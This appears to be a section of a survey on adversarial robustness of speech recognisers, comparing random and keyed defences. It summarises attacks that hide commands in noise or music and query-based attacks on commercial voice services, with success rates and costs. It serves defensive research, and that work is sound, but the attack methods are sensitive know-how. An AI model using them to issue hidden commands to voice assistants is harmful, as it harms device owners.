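*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) advises defenders to avoid randomness where possible. Its first argument is that an attacker can keep trying. If a random defence withstands a particular recording with probability 0.9 at each attempt, it withstands $N$ attempts with probability $0.9^N$, which is 35% after ten attempts and less than 10% after 22. A fixed transformation with the same average accuracy always withstands 90% of such recordings and always fails on the other 10%, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating an attempt. Lucas and colleagues call the effect of repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. On CIFAR-10 images, they found that randomised smoothing was less robust to repeated attempts than a version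 that always added the same noise.

They also found that fresh noise added less robustness than its designers had assumed. With at least five noisy copies per image, fixed and random smoothing were equally robust to white-box attacks. When a diffusion model cleaned the image before classification, accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns.

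The second argument is that randomness makes a defence hard to test. Gradients and outputs fluctuate, so a poorly executed attack may fail even against a weak defence. A tester can check a fixed system more directly by trying every point on a grid in a small region around an image and seeing whether PGD finds the same weaknesses. When Lucas and colleagues did this on a deterministic image defence, the grid search found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while PGD with a single start found only 63%.

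Some evidence favours randomness. Lucas and colleagues accept that it hampers attackers who can only send queries. Chen and colleagues found that most random transformations withstood such attackers in speaker recognition, even when the attacks passed through the defence, though they expected that other query methods might do better. Fresh noise is also necessary for a mathematical guarantee. Olivier and Raj prove that if a randomised recogniser stays below a given WER often enough, it will still do so more than half the time under any sufficiently small change to the recording. Verifying this for a single recording would take tens of thousands of transcriptions.

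### Whether a fixed key avoids the problem

A single recogniser with a fixed key avoids the Nag Factor because it always gives the same transcript for the same recording. But each new key gives the attacker another chance. If a recording works under 10% of keys, and a manufacturer gives each of 1,000 smart speakers its own key, the recording will work on about 100 of them. If a company changes its key every month, the attacker has a 10% chance each month and about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in a year. An ensemble that chooses different keyed models for each query is subject to the Nag Factor again, because the attacker gets another chance with every repetition.

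A fixed key also makes testing easier. The tester can attack the recogniser first with the key, to measure its robustness without any secret, and then without the key. The amount by which the attack weakens shows how much protection the secret adds. The tester would have to repeat this for several keys.

Lucas and colleagues leave open how much knowing a fixed seed helps an attacker, and a keyed defence depends on the answer. Their figures allow a rough estimate for images. If the network's weights stay the same, a recording or image computed without the seed is, on average, as likely to succeed on the first attempt against one secret noise pattern as against a fresh one. The results with fresh noise therefore also show how well an attacker can do without knowing the pattern. For smoothing with five or more copies, knowing the pattern made almost no difference, so keeping it secret would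 give almost no protection. For the diffusion model with one pattern, secrecy could make a difference of up to 21 percentage points, although noisy gradients may account for some of that.

The same reasoning applies to Olivier and Raj's speech system. If a secret key fixed its 16 noise patterns and nothing else changed, their attack at 25 dB should still produce an average WER of about 60% across keys. Retraining the recogniser for one set of patterns would also change its weights, so results with fresh noise cannot be used to predict how well an attack would then transfer.

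## Attacks that depend on neither the key nor the model's features

An attacker can fool a keyed recogniser without imitating it, either by changing the speech itself in ways that confuse many recognisers or by exploiting signal processing that nearly all recognisers share. If the target answers queries, the attacker can also use its transcripts to guide the attack. Whether a key stops these attacks depends on how much it changes the recogniser's response to sound.

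### Resynthesised speech

The gradient attacks described so far mostly add noise to the waveform. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, instead change a representation of the speech and rebuild the sound from it. WavLM first converts a recording $x$ into a series of vectors $E(x)$ that describe its sounds. The attacker adds a limited change $\delta$ to these vectors. A vocoder $V$, a neural network that turns such vectors back into a waveform, then produces

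$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta).$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$ so that a surrogate model, Whisper small, gives the correct transcript a low probability, while penalising unnatural sound. The method still uses the surrogate's gradients, but the recording has no separate layer of noise for a defence to remove.

The researchers tested eight defences on Whisper small. Four were forms of adversarial training, and the other four processed the audio around recognition. The table shows percentage WERs on English speech and includes the strongest of five earlier attacks for comparison.

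| Defence | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 99.5 | 75.4 |
| Adversarial training (average of four forms) | 5.8 | 33.7 | 69.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5 | 42.0 | 68.4 |
| WaveGuard | 6.8 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| AudioPure (a diffusion model) | 6.2 | 42.4 | 70.9 |
| PVP Vote | 4.8 | 79.5 | 78.6 |

The new attack causes a word error rate 36.2 points higher than the best earlier attack does against adversarial training. In a Chinese test, the gain was 31.3 points of character error rate. However, the new attack has almost no advantage in English against WaveGuard and PVP Vote, and an older attack causes more errors on the undefended model.

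Adversarial training is normally designed to protect only against small changes to the waveform. It therefore doesn't cover this attack, because a resynthesised recording can differ from the original at almost every sample and still sound nearly the same. The attack is still a realistic threat, since ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed the altered speech with a WER of only 5.5%.

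The same recordings also transferred to recognisers that were not used to compute them. Without defences, the WER was 52.96% for Whisper large, 39.8% for HuBERT and 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0. Across the Whisper and CTC models, the attack produced a WER on average 26.6 points higher than the strongest earlier attack did. When the researchers removed the attack objective and kept everything else, the WER was only 6.6%, so resynthesis alone does not explain the high error rates.

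### Whether a key would stop it

The linear approximation suggests why such an attack might survive a key. Let the matrix $J_V$ describe how the waveform responds to small changes in the vectors. The target's loss then changes by approximately

$$g^\top J_V\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is again the target's gradient. Only $J_V^\top g$ matters, which is the part of the gradient that concerns changes the vocoder can produce. Two recognisers may respond differently to arbitrary noise and still respond alike to these changes, because both have to tell speech sounds apart, with or without a key.

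The attack's transfer to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 supports this view. Neither model computes a log-mel spectrogram or shares weights with Whisper, so both differ from the surrogate far more than a keyed Whisper small would. However, WavLM belongs to the same family as these two models, so the attack may work on them partly because it changes features they share with WavLM.

The volunteers' accurate transcripts suggest that a key might still help. If people still hear the right words, the attack must exploit cues that recognisers use but listeners do not need. A recogniser trained under a key might use those cues less. Liao and colleagues tested neither a keyed recogniser nor a commercial service, so nobody knows how large any such effect is.

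### Sounds with the same features

Some attacks need no surrogate because they exploit the spectrogram computation. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) distorted spoken commands until they sounded like noise, but recognisers still transcribed them correctly. An attacker could therefore give a voice assistant a command that its owner hears only as a burst of noise.

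Their most effective distortion reverses very short stretches of the waveform. Consider a stretch of two samples, (3, 1). Its Fourier transform consists of the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. Reversing the samples gives (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. The spectrogram keeps only the magnitudes, 4 and 2, so the two versions look identical to the recogniser. If a distorted recording $x'$ has exactly the same features as the original $x$, then

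$$f_k(T_k\,\phi(x')) = f_k(T_k\,\phi(x))$$

for every key $k$. No key applied after the spectrogram can separate the two recordings.

In practice the match is only approximate. The reversed stretches could be as short as one to three milliseconds, much shorter than the windows recognisers analyse. The match was still close enough for the attack to work on all 12 systems in the study (ten speech recognisers and two speaker recognisers), seven of which were proprietary. The researchers produced about 20,000 working attack recordings without using any information about the models. A key that scrambles the waveform before the Fourier transform could break the match, since reversal would then change the magnitudes.

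*KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same weakness to hide commands in music. It alters a song until the song's MFCCs resemble those of a synthetic voice speaking the command, with a penalty for large changes to the song. The calculation runs on the attacker's computer and involves no recogniser. The attacker queries the target only to choose the weight of the penalty and to check the result. The same weight then works for other commands.

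All ten commands worked on each of five commercial services: Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. Only 3.2% of listeners could identify the hidden command after hearing the song twice, although the change was clearly audible, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB. The attack was weaker over the air, with an average success rate on three phone assistants of 60% at ten centimetres and 17% at one metre.

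Most of the proposed keys preserve the similarity that KenKu creates. If $a$ and $b$ are the log-mel features of the altered song and the real command, and $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, then

$$\|Qa - Qb\|_2 = \|a - b\|_2.$$

Permutations, sign flips and rotations therefore leave the song exactly as close to the command as before. The keyed recogniser has to recognise the real command, so it is likely to accept the song as well. It could still reject the song, because neural networks sometimes respond strongly to small differences, and MFCCs omit some of the detail in the log-mel spectrogram. A secret filterbank could also make the two recordings less similar. But the attack worked on all five services, which presumably did not all compute the same features.

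The attack also defeated Zeng and colleagues' detector, which compares the transcripts of several recognisers. In a test of that method, every altered song fooled at least four services at once. WaveGuard, whose transformations are public, reduced the attack's success rate to 64%.

### Removing what people do not miss

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that aims to make recognisers mistranscribe speech that people can still understand. The attack splits a recording into components, such as individual frequencies, and removes the faintest ones. The title comes from a recogniser that transcribed "No Evil" as "Kenansville".

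On five recognisers, the attack could cause at least 85% of common English words to be misrecognised while keeping them intelligible by the researchers' measure. Altering a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long, could also cause errors in the words after it. The researchers estimate that seven of the next ten words would be wrong on Facebook's Wit service, and two on Google's. In a telephone test with 61 people, accuracy was 90% on altered passages and 98% on unaltered ones. The researchers, using a strict 1% threshold, call the difference insignificant, but it would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold.

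A binary search takes at most 15 queries to find how much to remove. An attacker can also run the search on a different recogniser and send the target only the finished recording. The researchers estimate that recordings made on the most robust system would fool each of the others 42% to 87% of the time, compared with 3% to 31% for recordings made on the weakest system. These figures are rough because the researchers inferred them from how much distortion each system tolerated, without testing the recordings on the other systems.

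No key can restore components that the attacker has removed. Training on noisy or filtered speech, which requires no key, can make a recogniser depend less on those components. Google's model for telephone calls was harder to fool than its standard model, which the researchers attribute to noisy training data. Newer recognisers trained on more varied recordings may already be more robust than the ones in this study.

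### What the target's answers reveal

A keyed service applies its key to every recording it receives, so each answer comes from the complete keyed system. Suppose the service returns a score from which the attacker can calculate the loss $\ell_k$. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, sends the recording with a little noise in that direction and then in the opposite one, and compares the losses:

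$$\frac{\ell_k(x + \sigma u) - \ell_k(x - \sigma u)}{2\sigma} \approx u^\top g_k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $g_k$ is the gradient of the keyed recogniser. Each pair of queries thus lets the attacker measure one component of the gradient that the key was supposed to hide, without knowing the key.

Measuring the whole gradient this way would take too many queries to be practical. For a recording with $d$ samples, $n$ random directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For a ten-second clip, 1,600 directions (3,200 queries) give a cosine of only 0.1. An attacker with a good surrogate can get a better estimate without sending any queries. Practical query attacks therefore search a much smaller set of changes.

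*PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds short fragments of speech from a library of 453 clips to a person's command, using only the final transcript as feedback. An untargeted attack on the services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM took about 300 queries. Targeted attacks, such as turning "read my message" into "delete my message", took about 1,500 queries and succeeded 68% of the time. Occam, an earlier attack with the same access, succeeded every time but needed about 30,000 queries.

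*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distorts a speech synthesiser's internal representation of a command until people hear mostly stuttering, while checking that the target still transcribes the command. With the best settings, the attack worked in 95.8% of cases on Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent, using about 35 queries per recording. But the researchers made ten recordings for each command and kept the best, so a success took closer to 350 queries. A version that queries the service only to check the finished recording worked about a third of the time.

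ALIF, like the hidden commands of 2019, relies on the recogniser transcribing distorted speech that people cannot understand. A keyed transformation that preserves accuracy may well preserve that ability. However, a simple public transformation, reducing the sampling rate to 8,000 samples per second, left only 9 of 44 attack recordings working. Those recordings were not designed to survive downsampling, and the defender would have to check how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary speech.

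Research on query attacks has continued. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) describes an attack on Whisper tiny that uses speech synthesis and has access only to transcripts. The researchers set Whisper to give the same transcript for the same audio every time, because random variation would disturb the search. A recogniser with one fixed key normally does this too, which makes it convenient to attack. *IO-RAE* (2026) describes a privacy tool that changes recordings in a way the owner can later reverse. In a test, it made Google's service fail on all 50 recordings.

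*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) points out that attacks that don't use gradients still apply to keyed image classifiers. It proposes a system that decides by a vote among models with different keys but shows users the probability from only one of them. PhantomSound needs only the transcript, which a speech service has to return even if it hides its scores in a similar way.

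### Making queries harder

Hiding scores may slow attackers very little. When Guo and colleagues attacked two versions of DeepSpeech, PhantomSound needed 185 and 226 queries respectively using only transcripts, while an attack that also used scores needed 206 and 197.

Limiting the query rate has a clearer effect. Amazon's service took about 26 seconds to answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for Google's. The researchers calculated that a targeted attack would therefore take about nine hours on Amazon and less than ten minutes on Google. But a company that transcribes thousands of customer calls a day also needs fast answers, and an attacker can open several accounts.

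Attackers can easily afford the queries. Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google, so 1,500 queries would cost about $6. To detect an attack, a service could look for long series of nearly identical recordings. It would then have to store some trace of its users' speech, and it might block people who repeat a command because the assistant misrecognised it.

Some companies restrict who may use their services. According to *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon had limited access to theirs by early 2025. The researchers asked two smaller companies for permission to test and did not get it. Such restrictions keep out independent testers as well as attackers, so weaknesses may go undiscovered for longer.

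None of these measures stops a recording that the attacker finished elsewhere. The service receives it once, and it looks like any other request.

### Losing the key

The damage from a leak depends on whether the attacker has the key, the weights or both. An attacker with the key but not the weights can train surrogates under the correct key. If the attacker also has similar training data, these surrogates differ from the target only as two training runs differ, so the protection drops to the seed baseline. An attacker with only the weights can try the bypass attack of Rusu and colleagues, and one with both can use ordinary PGD.

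Insiders often have both the key and the model's weights. The training program needs the key to scramble the features, and the engineers who work on it may also have access to the finished weights. A company can store the key and the weights separately and record who uses them, though this is less convenient. Separate storage does not help if one employee can access both.

A device in a customer's home is harder to protect than a server. A manufacturer can put the key in secure hardware, a part of the chip that other programs cannot read. But if the scrambled features pass to an ordinary processor, an attacker who can read them there can calculate the key from less than a second of sound. To prevent this, the secure hardware would have to run the network as well. At two bytes per weight, Whisper tiny needs about 80 megabytes, but the large model needs about 3 gigabytes, far more than such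 hardware usually offers.

An attacker can query a device even if its secure hardware is perfect. They can buy a smart speaker and play 1,500 altered commands to it, at six seconds each, in two and a half hours. If the speaker recognises speech without contacting a server, the manufacturer never sees those queries.

With a shared key, the result works on every other speaker too, and separate keys help only as far as attacks fail to transfer between them. Suppose a manufacturer divides its devices into $G$ equal groups, each with its own key, and a recording made for one group works on any other group with probability $p$. The expected share of devices at risk is

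$$\frac{1}{G} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)p.$$

If $p$ is 10%, ten groups leave 19% of devices at risk, 100 groups leave 10.9%, and 1,000 groups leave 10.1%. Going from 100 to 1,000 groups therefore requires ten times as much training but reduces the share at risk by only 0.8 percentage points. If one round of fine-tuning takes ten hours on a graphics processor, 100 keys would take 1,000 hours, and separate keys for a million devices would take ten million hours.

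### Replacing the key

To change the key, the company has to retrain the model, check its accuracy again and send new weights to every device. For a large model on many kinds of device, testing alone might take more than a month. Starting from a pretrained model, as *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) does for images, should reduce the work of training but not of testing and delivery.

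Replacing the key regularly makes a stolen key less useful and may disable recordings that attackers have stored, but it does little against an attacker who can make a new recording in ten minutes. Cheng and colleagues collected between 50 and 100 working recordings for each service in October 2022 and tried them again three months later. All of them still worked on Amazon, 94% on Tencent, 92% on Azure and 74% on iFlytek. These results suggest that attacks which keep the main sounds of a command can outlast ordinary updates. However, nobody outside these companies knows how much the recognisers had changed in the meantime, so we can't use the results to predict the effect of a new key.

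Rearranging the first layer's weights to match a new key would not stop any of these attack recordings from working. Anyone who finds an easy way to change keys should therefore test the updated system on old attack recordings before relying on it.
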